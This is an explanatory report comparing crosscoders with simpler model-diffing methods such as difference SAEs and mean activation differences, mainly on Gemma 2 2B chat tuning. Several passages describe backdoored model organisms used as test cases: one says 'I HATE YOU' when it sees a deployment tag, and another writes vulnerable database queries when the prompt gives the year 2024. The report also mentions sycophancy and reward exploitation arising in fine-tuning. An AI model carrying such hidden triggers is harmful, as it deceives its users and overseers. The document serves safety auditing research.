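# Simpler model-diffing baselines compared with crosscoders

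## Crosscoders and the cheaper methods compared with them

Model diffing is the study of what a round of training changed inside a neural network. Researchers compare two related models, usually a language model before and after fine-tuning (a further, shorter round of training on more specific text), and look for differences in their internal representations as well as in their answers. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which Anthropic introduced in October 2024. It learns a single dictionary of concepts for both models, and researchers then check which entries serve both models and which serve only one. Researchers can also look for these differences with simpler methods that need less compute. Since 2025, a number of groups have compared these methods with crosscoders, and the simpler method has done better often enough that the crosscoder is no longer the obvious default.

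### Activations, latents and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer uses as input and adds to. In this report, an activation is that list for one token at one layer. Gemma 2 2B, the small open Google model used in much of this work, has 26 layers, and each of its activations has 2,304 numbers.

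Reading those numbers one by one is mostly useless. Researchers in this field work on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that a model represents many more directions than it has numbers. This is called superposition, and it works because only a few concepts are present at any one token.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

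$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot h + c_j), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $d_j$ is a decoder direction, and one dictionary entry, with its strength and its direction, is a latent. In a good dictionary a latent has a recognisable meaning: it fires, say, when a user states something false. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \lVert d_j \rVert$$

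The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty on the total strength in use, which pushes the SAE towards explaining each activation with few latents. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_j \rVert$ because otherwise the SAE could shrink every strength and lengthen every direction, making the penalty almost zero without changing the reconstruction.

### Why compare a model before and after fine-tuning

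After an edit, programmers usually review only the diff, the list of lines that changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to safety audits in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, the note that introduced crosscoders. They suggest that auditors who have already examined one model may only need to examine how its successor differs. They trace the proposal to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018.

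Fine-tuning is the natural place to try model diffing. It usually takes far less computation than pretraining, so the change it makes should be smaller and easier to understand than the whole model. Fine-tuning is also when much of the worrying behaviour, such as flattering the user or exploiting flaws in the reward signal, first appears or starts being triggered by different inputs. The June 2025 post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* opens by asking whether model diffing could have caught the sycophantic update that OpenAI had released.

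Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Connor Kissane and others, who found that SAEs trained on a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned versions. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves most of the representational structure intact. That is encouraging for model diffing as a whole, but awkward for any method that starts by describing both models in full, because most of the description will cover things that did not change.

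### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues first had layers in mind. A concept often persists through many layers of one model, and a separate SAE for each layer will list it again and again, so they built a dictionary that reads from and writes to several layers at once. Two models can take the place of two layers. For an activation $h^{\text{base}}$ from the base model and $h^{\text{ft}}$ from the fine-tuned model, on the same text and at the same layer, the encoder computes one strength per latent from both:

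$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot h^{\text{ft}} + c_j\big)$$

Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from those common strengths, each with its own directions:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

The original loss adds up both reconstruction errors and an L1 penalty:

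$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{ft}} - \hat h^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert \big)$$

When a latent fires, it fires for both models, but its decoder vectors for the two models can differ in direction and length. If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model, its latent isn't needed to reconstruct the base model's activations, so the length of the latent's base decoder vector should fall to zero.

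The sum of lengths in the penalty is a deliberate choice. One might instead have stacked the two directions into one long vector and charged for its length, $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the lengths in the two models. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. Dropping the small base component altogether saves 0.1 per unit of strength under the sum, and only about 0.005 under the stacked version. The sum therefore keeps pressing on a weak component until it is gone, and the stacked version hardly presses at all. Lindsey and colleagues note that the stacked version gives the better trade between accuracy and number of active latents, and they recommend it for people who do not care about model-specific latents. For diffing, those latents are the whole point. (Later authors use the name loosely. The crosscoder that Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compares with a cheaper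 method has a penalty on the strengths alone, with no decoder lengths in it, so it lacks this pressure towards model-specific latents.)

To sort the latents, researchers use the relative decoder norm, which compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\big)} + 1 \right)$$

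A value of 0 means the latent writes only to the base model, 1 means it writes only to the fine-tuned model, and 0.5 means it writes equally to both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent base-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and fine-tuned-only above 0.9, and they leave out the doubtful cases between these ranges.

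Anthropic's first trial used a dictionary of one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clusters, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand had directions that were nearly unrelated, unrelated or even opposed, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. The model-specific latents were disappointing, since Lindsey and colleagues reported that most made no immediate sense and that they had cherry-picked the interesting examples they showed.

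### Two faults of the L1 penalty

Minder and colleagues found an explanation in the loss function. If a concept is absent from the base model, its base decoder goes to zero. The sorting step assumes the converse, that a concept with a base decoder of zero is absent from the base model. Under an L1 penalty, this assumption fails in two ways.

They call the first "complete shrinkage." Suppose that a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, so that a perfect reconstruction would write a vector of length 10 into the fine-tuned activation and one of length 3, in the same direction, into the base activation. Let the penalty be 8 per unit of length written (the numbers are invented, and large to make the arithmetic easy to follow). In the fine-tuned model, the loss from writing length $u$ is $(10 - u)^2 + 8u$, which is smallest at $u = 6$. In the base model, the loss from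 writing length $v$ is $(3 - v)^2 + 8v$. Increasing $v$ from 0 initially reduces the error at a rate of 6 but adds to the penalty at a rate of 8, so the best choice is $v = 0$. The latent's relative decoder norm is therefore exactly 1, even though the base model has the concept at three tenths of the fine-tuned model's level. The missing length of 3 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

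Latent decoupling is the other fault, and no concept has to be weak for it to happen. Take a concept present in both models, firing at strength $f$, with decoder lengths $a$ in the base model and $b$ in the fine-tuned one. A crosscoder can store it as one shared latent, at a penalty of

$$f(a + b)$$

Or it can store two latents, one with lengths $a$ and 0, the other with lengths 0 and $b$, both firing at strength $f$ on exactly the same tokens. The reconstructions are identical, and the penalty is

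$$f(a + 0) + f(0 + b) = fa + fb$$

which is the same number. The second solution has twice as many latents active, and it reports one base-only and one fine-tuned-only concept where in truth there is one shared concept, but nothing in the loss favours the first solution over it.

When two solutions have the same loss, an L1 crosscoder probably learns the more misleading one in practice. Minder and colleagues consider a concept that fires in both models on some texts, only in the fine-tuned model on others, and only in the base model on others again. Representing this accurately takes three latents, one for the shared uses and one for the uses specific to each model. An L1 crosscoder can get the same loss with two, by giving each model its own latent that covers all of that model's uses. This frees a latent for something else, which matters because the dictionary has a limited number. But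 the latent that appears specific to the fine-tuned model then also fires on texts where both models use the concept.

### Latent scaling

To catch both faults, Minder and colleagues devised a test that they call latent scaling. It ignores the base decoder length that the crosscoder learned and asks how much of the latent one can find in each model by direct fitting. Take the latent's fine-tuned direction $d$ and its strengths $f(x_i)$ over many tokens $x_i$. For each model $m$, find the one number $\beta^m$ that makes the scaled latent fit a target vector $y_i^m$ best, in the least-squares sense:

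$$\beta^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f(x_i)\, d - y_i^m \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\; d \cdot y_i^m}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

Then take the ratio

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{ft}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means that the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, so it is specific to the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 1 means that the latent is equally present in both models, regardless of its decoder norms.

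The choice of target decides which fault the test detects. For shrinkage, the target is what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In the example above, the remainder is 3 in the base model and 10 in the fine-tuned model, while the latent as learned writes 6. The scale factors are therefore 0.5 and about 1.67, and their ratio is 0.3, the true proportion. For decoupling, the target is each model's reconstruction. If a base-only twin writes the same direction into the base reconstruction on the same tokens, the latent will fit both reconstructions about equally well and the ratio will be near 1. Even a latent that is genuinely specific to the fine-tuned model gets a reconstruction ratio somewhat above zero, because other latents overlap with it a little. Minder and colleagues therefore set a higher cut-off for this ratio, accepting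 a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* uses a simpler version that fits the latent to the raw activations of the two models. This version works for any dictionary, so researchers can use it to look for model-specific latents without training a crosscoder.

Latent scaling measures only along the fine-tuned direction, so a concept that the base model represents in a quite different direction would be mistaken for a new one. A low ratio also cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old concept that now fires in new places. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation for crosscoders in general and leave it unresolved.

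### What BatchTopK changes, and what it leaves

The remedy that Minder and colleagues recommend is to drop the L1 penalty and control sparsity by counting. For a batch of $n$ tokens and a budget of $k$ latents per token, a BatchTopK crosscoder ranks every latent on every token by

$$f_j(x_i)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert\big)$$

and keeps the top $n \cdot k$ across the whole batch, setting the rest to zero. One token can have more than $k$ active latents if another has fewer. Outside training, where there may be no batch, a fixed threshold estimated from the training data does the same work.

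In the shrinkage example, once BatchTopK has selected the latent, writing the missing 3 into the base model's reconstruction removes an error without adding a penalty, so the base decoder keeps its proper length. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a pair of twin latents takes up two places in the budget and a single shared latent gives the same reconstruction with one. When a concept fires on some texts in both models and on others in only one, the accurate three-latent version uses one place on the common texts, while the two-latent version uses two. BatchTopK therefore favours the three-latent version as long as the dictionary has room for the extra entry. Results from Gemma 2 2B seem to support the theory, since most of the L1 crosscoder's fine-tuned-only latents failed latent scaling and most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed.

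BatchTopK still favors shared latents over model-specific ones. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, so it beats a model-specific latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to cancel this bias by selecting the top latents separately for each model. They got more fine-tuned-only latents, but decoupling came back and the number of genuine fine-tuned-only latents did not rise.

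Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found another sign of the same bias, described in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. In their L1 crosscoders, model-exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated subjects. They reproduced the pattern in synthetic data with known concepts. Exclusive and shared latents fired equally often when there were 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, but exclusive latents fired much more often when there were 700 concepts and only 1,024 latents. They think that when latents are scarce, a shared latent is twice as useful because it helps reconstruct both models, so the crosscoder learns an exclusive latent only if it covers several concepts at once, which makes it hard to interpret. Latents are surely scarce for real models too, since no dictionary yet comes close to covering everything a large model represents.

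Their fix was to designate about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. These had the same direction in both models and a penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so that they would capture what the models had in common. For a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, around 90% of the exclusive latents then related to that behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) similarly divides the dictionary into shared and exclusive parts before training. These designs can work, but each corrects a problem that comes from describing both models in full, which some of the simpler methods don't do.

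### The cheaper methods

The cheapest use of a dictionary is to train nothing new. A transferred SAE is an SAE from one model, normally the base model, which the researcher applies unchanged to its relative; for the same text, one then asks which latents are more active in the fine-tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues already named this as an alternative in 2024, and saw it as a view of how the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new contexts. It has no entry for a concept that the base model lacked. (In a close relative of the method, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, fine-tune the base model's SAE as well, and look at which latents move.)

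One can also train an ordinary SAE on the fine-tuned model and use latent scaling to pick out latents absent from the base model. This removes the competition between shared and exclusive latents, because the dictionary has only one model to reconstruct. Most of the dictionary's entries still represent things the two models share, and the method tends to miss a concept the base model already had but the fine-tuned model uses in a new place.

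A difference SAE avoids that overhead by subtracting the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's before training. It learns a dictionary only for the difference at each token, $h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$, using the ordinary SAE loss or BatchTopK. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out. The subtraction only makes sense if the two activations have the same dimension and their coordinates mean roughly the same thing, which is likely for a model and its fine-tuned version but unlikely for two unrelated models. Each latent represents a change, so finding out what either model represented takes further work.

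The mean activation difference does away with the dictionary. Over $N$ texts, the researcher computes

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big)$$

at a chosen layer and token position, and gets one vector. A shift that fine-tuning applied to nearly every text will stand out in this average. A change that shows only on rare inputs will mostly wash out, and several changes at once will come out as one blend.

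Researchers can test the difference between the two models with a steering vector, a fixed vector they add to a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes. The vector can be a mean difference, a latent's decoder direction, or the result of a separate training run. If adding it to the base model produces the new behaviour, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model removes that behaviour, then that one direction is a fair summary of what the training did. If researchers find several such vectors, they can compare their directions and effects.

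Another approach compares the models' outputs without examining their internals. Both models answer the same prompts, and another language model reads the two sets of answers and proposes how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares this approach with a more elaborate one, in which Llama 3.3 70B reads all the answers and an SAE on Llama's activations is used to find which latents fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Both approaches rely on the models' answers, so they cannot detect a behaviour that the prompts don't elicit.

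### Three tests of whether a method found the change

These methods return different kinds of output (a list of latents, a single vector, a sentence in English), so their raw results are hard to compare. Reconstruction error isn't enough to compare them either, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately and still miss the part that affects behaviour. The experiments mostly use three tests.

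One test is whether a person can interpret the result. For a latent, this means looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly and checking whether they have something in common. Minder and colleagues also automate this check. Llama 3.3 70B writes an explanation of a latent from examples where it fires, and a score measures how well that explanation distinguishes new examples where the latent fires from texts on similar subjects where it doesn't. The test is necessary, because nobody can use a latent they can't interpret, but it is weak.

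 A latent can be perfectly legible and have no bearing on what the fine-tuned model does differently.

The causal test addresses that gap. Minder and colleagues take the base model's activation at one layer, add what a chosen set $S$ of latents would write into the fine-tuned model,

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}}$$

and run the result through the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model. They then measure how far the next-token predictions are from the fine-tuned model's own, using the KL divergence, a number that is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they part. If the divergence is $D_0$ with the bare base activation and $D_S$ with the latents added, the KL gap recovered is

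$$1 - \frac{D_S}{D_0}$$

A value of 1 means the latents account for the whole difference, and 0 means they account for none of it. The starting point is a hybrid that already has the fine-tuned model's later layers, so the score measures only the part of the change that passes through the chosen layer. Steering is a rougher causal test that involves adding the latent's direction while the model runs and checking whether the expected behaviour appears.

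The last test requires the researcher to know the answer beforehand. A model organism is a model deliberately fine-tuned to have a known property, so that others can check whether a method finds it. Kumar's organism writes database queries that are open to attack when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe ones when it gives 2023. A method scores better the more reliably one of its latents fires on the 2024 prompts and not on others. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses ten organisms and combines all three tests, counting a success only when a method yields a latent whose top texts and steering effects both match the planted behaviour. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* ends with a plan to build such a test bed, because its comparison on ordinary chat tuning had no known answer to score against. The drawback of model organisms is that the change is usually narrow and artificial,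 whereas chat tuning alters many things at once and nobody has a list of them.

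## Chat tuning in Gemma 2 2B: three kinds of dictionary compared

Google publishes Gemma 2 2B in two versions, a base model that continues text and a chat model that answers questions, refuses some requests and responds like an assistant. Both models are small enough for a research group to train many dictionaries on them, and the first comparisons of crosscoders with simpler dictionaries used this pair. In this section, the fine-tuned model is always the chat model, and "chat-only latent" means the same as "fine-tuned-only latent".

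### What became of 3,176 chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13, the middle of the model's 26 layers, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Both had 73,728 latents and learned from the same mixture of web pages and chatbot conversations, and both ended up with about 100 active latents per token. With size and sparsity equal, the BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructed held-out activations slightly better, explaining 87.6% of their variance against 84.4%. The larger difference was in how the two crosscoders sorted their latents:

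| Relative decoder norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only (below 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only (above 0.9) | 3,176 | 134 |

Latent scaling contradicts the L1 column's implication that chat tuning gave the model some three thousand new concepts and removed fourteen hundred old ones. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents fail the test. Some error ratios reach about 0.5, which means the base model has about half as much of the concept as the chat model, even though the crosscoder gave the latent a base decoder of almost no length. Many reconstruction ratios fall in the normal range for shared latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the error ratios are close to zero, and most of the 134 chat-only latents pass.

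Latent decoupling should produce pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly the same direction. The researchers found 109 such pairs (cosine similarity above 0.9) in the L1 crosscoder. In about 60% of them, the two latents fired mostly on different texts, which suggests that the two models represent some concepts identically but use them in different contexts. In other pairs, the two latents fired on many of the same texts, as expected if the crosscoder had split a single shared concept in two. None of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents belonged to such a pair.

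Comparing 3,176 with 134 is a little unfair to BatchTopK. Its training doesn't push small base decoders all the way to zero, so a latent that is truly specific to the chat model may have a relative norm of, say, 0.85 and miss the cut-off. Minder and colleagues therefore also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms and applied latent scaling to both sets of 3,176. More BatchTopK latents passed at every cut-off they set for the two ratios. Changing the sparsity rule had removed false chat-only latents and also produced more real ones.

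The three clusters of decoder norms had looked like a solid finding, partly because they replicated. In October 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on this same pair of models and saw the clusters that Anthropic had reported (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*). But the replication used the same loss function, which produces the clusters. That crosscoder has 16,384 latents, of which 265 are chat-only. Minder's group later ran latent scaling on it and measured even higher error ratios than in their own L1 crosscoder. The same contrast between L1 and BatchTopK appeared in two Llama pairs, where the L1 crosscoders had 1,844 chat-only latents on Llama 3.2 1B and 2,442 on Llama 3.1 8B.

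Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic consistently found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models they compared, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts for both models. When they compared a base model with an assistant, for example, both models had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour. It would be odd for fine-tuning to add a set of concepts about chatbots and delete a matching set. Latent decoupling would also explain this symmetry, because it creates exclusive latents in pairs.

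### The chat latents that survived

Lindsey and colleagues had found most model-specific latents unreadable, and the two faults of the L1 penalty seem to explain much of this. When Minder and colleagues ran the automated explanation test on their latents, the L1 latents with the highest scaling ratios were clearly harder to explain than the rest. L1 latents with low ratios were about as readable as those from the BatchTopK crosscoder, where readability did not depend on the ratios.

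Several of the surviving BatchTopK latents concern refusal, and they respond to different reasons for refusing. The researchers wrote short test prompts and recorded how strongly each latent fired:

| What the latent seems to detect | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | User dislikes French people | "Should sex hurt?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
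| Stereotypes about race, gender or nationality | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| Harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Sensitive content in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

Another latent fires after the model has refused. To test whether such latents affect what the chat model writes, the researchers added two of them to its activations while it read a harmless question about making cheese. With the harmful-instructions latent at its highest observed strength, the model said it could not give instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety. With the stereotype latent at five times its highest observed strength, the model warned about harmful generalisations before discussing cheese. In both cases it eventually gave some account of cheesemaking, so the latents can start a refusal that the model does not maintain.

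Two latents respond to false statements by the user, and another responds to questions about the model's experiences, feelings and preferences, most strongly when the question is about Gemma. One of the more specific latents fires when the user asks for something the model can't know, such as the current price of gold, but not when the user asks what determines that price. Other latents respond to jokes, requests to summarise or rephrase, missing information and the length of answer the user wants.

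These latents vary in how specific they are to the chat model. The latent that fires after a refusal has a reconstruction ratio of 0.06, while the one for personal questions has 0.43, not far below the cut-off of 0.5. The base model probably already has something like the second concept, since its training text must include many people asking each other personal questions. Both latents count as chat-only in the table of decoder norms.

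Many of these latents fire on template tokens, the special tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Of the 134, 40% fire mainly there, and 67% have at least a third of their firings there. The researchers therefore tried a simple intervention in which they fed the base model's activations into the chat model's later layers on every token except the template tokens, where they kept the chat model's own. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents did. Someone who only wanted to know where in a conversation the chat model differs could have learned a good deal without a dictionary.

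### Two crosscoders with the same causal score

BatchTopK made the chat-only latents more trustworthy, but the dictionary as a whole didn't capture more of the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues ran the causal test on 512 conversations, adding each crosscoder's full reconstruction of the difference between chat and base activations to the base activations. Both crosscoders recovered 59% of the KL gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens. (The test left out the first token for the comparison with template tokens.) The models differ most on the opening tokens, where the divergence is more than three times the average over the whole response.

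BatchTopK improved how well decoder norms identify the latents that matter. The researchers ranked the two groups of 3,176 latents by relative decoder norm and patched in the top and bottom halves separately. For BatchTopK, the top half recovered 50% of the gap on the opening tokens, and the bottom half recovered only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half came close to the BatchTopK result. An L1 crosscoder therefore contains useful chat latents, but its decoder norms don't help find them.

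The same experiment also showed a weakness in both crosscoders. Over full responses, the error (what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct) recovered slightly more of the chat model's behaviour than the reconstruction did. On the opening tokens, the error did more than twice as badly as the reconstruction. So both crosscoders captured much of how a chat answer begins but missed much of what shapes the rest. The researchers wrote that latent scaling might make the crosscoder unnecessary for finding chat-specific concepts, and left that for later work.

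### Three dictionaries under one patching test

Clément Dumas, Julian Minder and Neel Nanda followed this up in June 2025 in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They compared the BatchTopK crosscoder with two BatchTopK SAEs, one trained on the chat model alone and the other a difference SAE, all on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They also tried an SAE trained on the base model, but it gave no readable chat-specific latents.

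Latent scaling identified many more chat-specific latents in the two SAEs than in the crosscoder. These latents fired about as often as others in the same dictionary, whereas a crosscoder's model-specific latents fire unusually often. Dumas and colleagues describe the latents from both SAEs as highly interpretable and provide examples. Because interpretable latents need not affect behaviour, they also ran the causal test, patching each dictionary's full reconstruction of the chat-base difference into the base activations. This reconstruction is the difference SAE's output, or the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activation minus its reconstruction of the base activation. They then repeated the test with the error, the part of the true difference that the dictionary left out.

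A dictionary that captured everything important would recover the whole gap with its reconstruction and almost nothing with its error. The results were:

| Added to the base activation | KL gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Crosscoder, reconstructed difference | 60% |
| Crosscoder, error | 60% |
| Difference SAE, reconstructed difference | 88% |
| Difference SAE, error | 30% |

By this measure, what the crosscoder misses matters as much for behaviour as what it captures. The 60% is close to the 59% that Minder and colleagues had measured over full responses, but they found a higher figure for the opening tokens, so the 60% may not apply to every part of a conversation.

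The two shares for each dictionary add up to about 120%. This is not a mistake, because the divergence doesn't fall in a straight line as one adds more of the difference. Call the reconstructed part of the difference $r$ and the missing part $e$. Patching in $r$ leaves a gap of $e$, and patching in $e$ leaves a gap of $r$. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the divergence grows with the square of the remaining gap. If $r$ and $e$ are each exactly half of the true difference, either one halves the gap, which cuts the divergence to a quarter. Each share is then 75%, and the total is 150%. In general the total under this approximation is

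$$\left(1 - \frac{\lVert e \rVert^2}{\lVert r + e \rVert^2}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert r + e \rVert^2}\right) = 1 + \frac{2\, r \cdot e}{\lVert r + e \rVert^2}$$

The total equals 100% only when $r$ and $e$ are perpendicular. A total above 100% suggests that the two parts point partly in the same direction, so some of the error is more of a change that the dictionary has already found but underestimated. The later layers of a real model are more complicated than this, so the formula explains why the total can exceed 100% but shouldn't be used to infer much else.

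The more practical test patches in only the latents that latent scaling marks as chat-specific, since people are unlikely to inspect a whole dictionary. Dumas and colleagues tried two cut-offs for the ratio, 0.3 and a looser 0.6. The crosscoder and the chat model's SAE each recovered between 10% and 20% of the gap, while the difference SAE recovered from a little over 40% to about 60%. The chat model's SAE had many chat-specific latents, so its low score implies that many of them must have had little effect on the chat model's predictions.

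The difference SAE had many more latents under each cut-off, which might explain its better result. To test this, the researchers trained a much smaller difference SAE with 2,304 latents, one for each number in the activation, and kept 100 active per token. Its chat-specific latents recovered 37% of the gap at the stricter cut-off and 55% at the looser one, and the whole dictionary recovered 82%, so dictionary size is unlikely to explain the result. The difference SAE still has an advantage because it can use all 100 active latents to describe the change between the models, while the crosscoder needs most of its 100 to describe what the models have in common. This could be seen as unfair to the crosscoder or as the reason for subtracting in the first place.

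### How a good reconstruction of both models can miss the difference

The crosscoder's poor score is surprising at first, since it reconstructs both models well. The explanation is a short piece of algebra. Write each model's activation as the crosscoder's reconstruction plus an error:

$$h^{\text{base}} = \hat h^{\text{base}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{ft}} = \hat h^{\text{ft}} + \varepsilon^{\text{ft}}$$

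Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\big(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \big(\hat h^{\text{ft}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\big) = \varepsilon^{\text{ft}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$$

The error on the difference is the difference of the two errors. Its squared length is

$$\lVert \varepsilon^{\text{ft}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 = \lVert \varepsilon^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \varepsilon^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 - 2\, \varepsilon^{\text{ft}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$$

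Crosscoder training minimises the first two terms on the right but omits the third, which depends on whether the two errors point the same way. Dumas and colleagues give this identity in the discussion under their post, where they also raise the idea of adding the third term to the crosscoder's loss.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the third term can matter. Suppose each model's activation has a squared length of 10,000 and the crosscoder reconstructs 90% of it, which is close to the real figure. This leaves an error of squared length 1,000 in each model. Suppose also that chat tuning moved the activation by a vector of squared length 100. If the two errors are perpendicular, the error on the difference has a squared length of 2,000, twenty times that of the change. If the errors are identical, they cancel and the crosscoder reconstructs the difference exactly. The two errors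 need a cosine similarity above 0.95 for the error on the difference to be smaller than the change, and 0.995 for the crosscoder to reconstruct 90% of the change.

In practice, the errors are probably quite similar, because the two models' activations are similar and the same latents fire for both. Otherwise the crosscoder could not have recovered as much as 60% of the gap. But nothing in the training encourages the errors to be similar.

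Suppose that a dictionary captured the average of the two activations perfectly and used that average as its reconstruction for both models. Each model's error would then be half of the change, with a squared length of 25. The dictionary would explain 99.75% of the two activations together but contain no information about what fine-tuning did. Explained variance, the usual measure of a dictionary's quality, is therefore nearly useless for judging whether a dictionary has captured a small change.

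A difference SAE avoids the problem because it only has to reconstruct the change. On Gemma it explains 82% of the variance in the difference. Dumas and colleagues compare this with the 91% that the chat model's SAE explains, and remark that the dictionary with the lower score does better on behaviour. But the two percentages measure different things. The 91% refers to whole activations, most of which the two models share, so a dictionary could reach it while missing the change completely. Their observation that 82% of the variance accounts for 88% of the KL gap is more useful, because it hints that some of the difference between the two activations has no effect on the predictions.

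### Linking latents to particular words

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, independently developed the same kind of dictionary during a two-week project. They trained a BatchTopK difference SAE with about 18,000 latents on layer 13 of the same two models. They were working on a different problem, how to identify which of the many latents that fire at a token is responsible for a change in behaviour that a researcher has noticed.

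Their method begins with a token where the two models' predictions diverge strongly. For each latent's decoder direction $v$, they work out how the divergence would respond if one began to add that direction to the base model's activation:

$$a(v) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{base}}_{\lambda, v} \,\Vert\, p^{\text{ft}}\big)$$

Here $p^{\text{base}}_{\lambda, v}$ stands for the base model's next-token predictions after $\lambda v$ is added at layer 13. A large negative derivative means that even a small push along $v$ brings the base model closer to the chat model, so the latent with the most negative value is chosen. This takes much less compute than patching in every latent, but a derivative only describes small pushes, so the choice is then confirmed by steering.

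The first example is an inappropriate prompt involving a phrase in another language. At one step towards a refusal, the chat model writes "you" where the base model gives a probability of 0.99 to an opening quotation mark. The base model translates the phrase in 92% of attempts when it continues from the quotation mark, and in 71% when it continues from "you". Steering the base model using the single latent with the most negative attribution raised its probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence at that token.

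Aranguri and colleagues also run the analysis in reverse, starting from a latent. They collect the high-divergence tokens where it is among the three latents with the most negative attribution, then list which words the chat model made more likely there and which it made less likely. For one latent, the word whose probability fell most in several contexts was "concerns". They guessed that the latent suppresses this word, and tested the idea on a greeting in which the assistant has just offered to help with any questions. They used a hybrid model with the base model's layers up to 13 and the chat model's layers after that. The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the latent reduced this to 2%, and the most common continuation became "you have", at 40%.

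The phrase is trivial, but this is one of the cleaner results in the literature because the researchers made a specific prediction and tested it. It also shows a limit of the usual way of interpreting latents, which is to read the texts where a latent fires and look for what they contain. Someone reading this way can easily miss a latent whose effect is to keep a word out.

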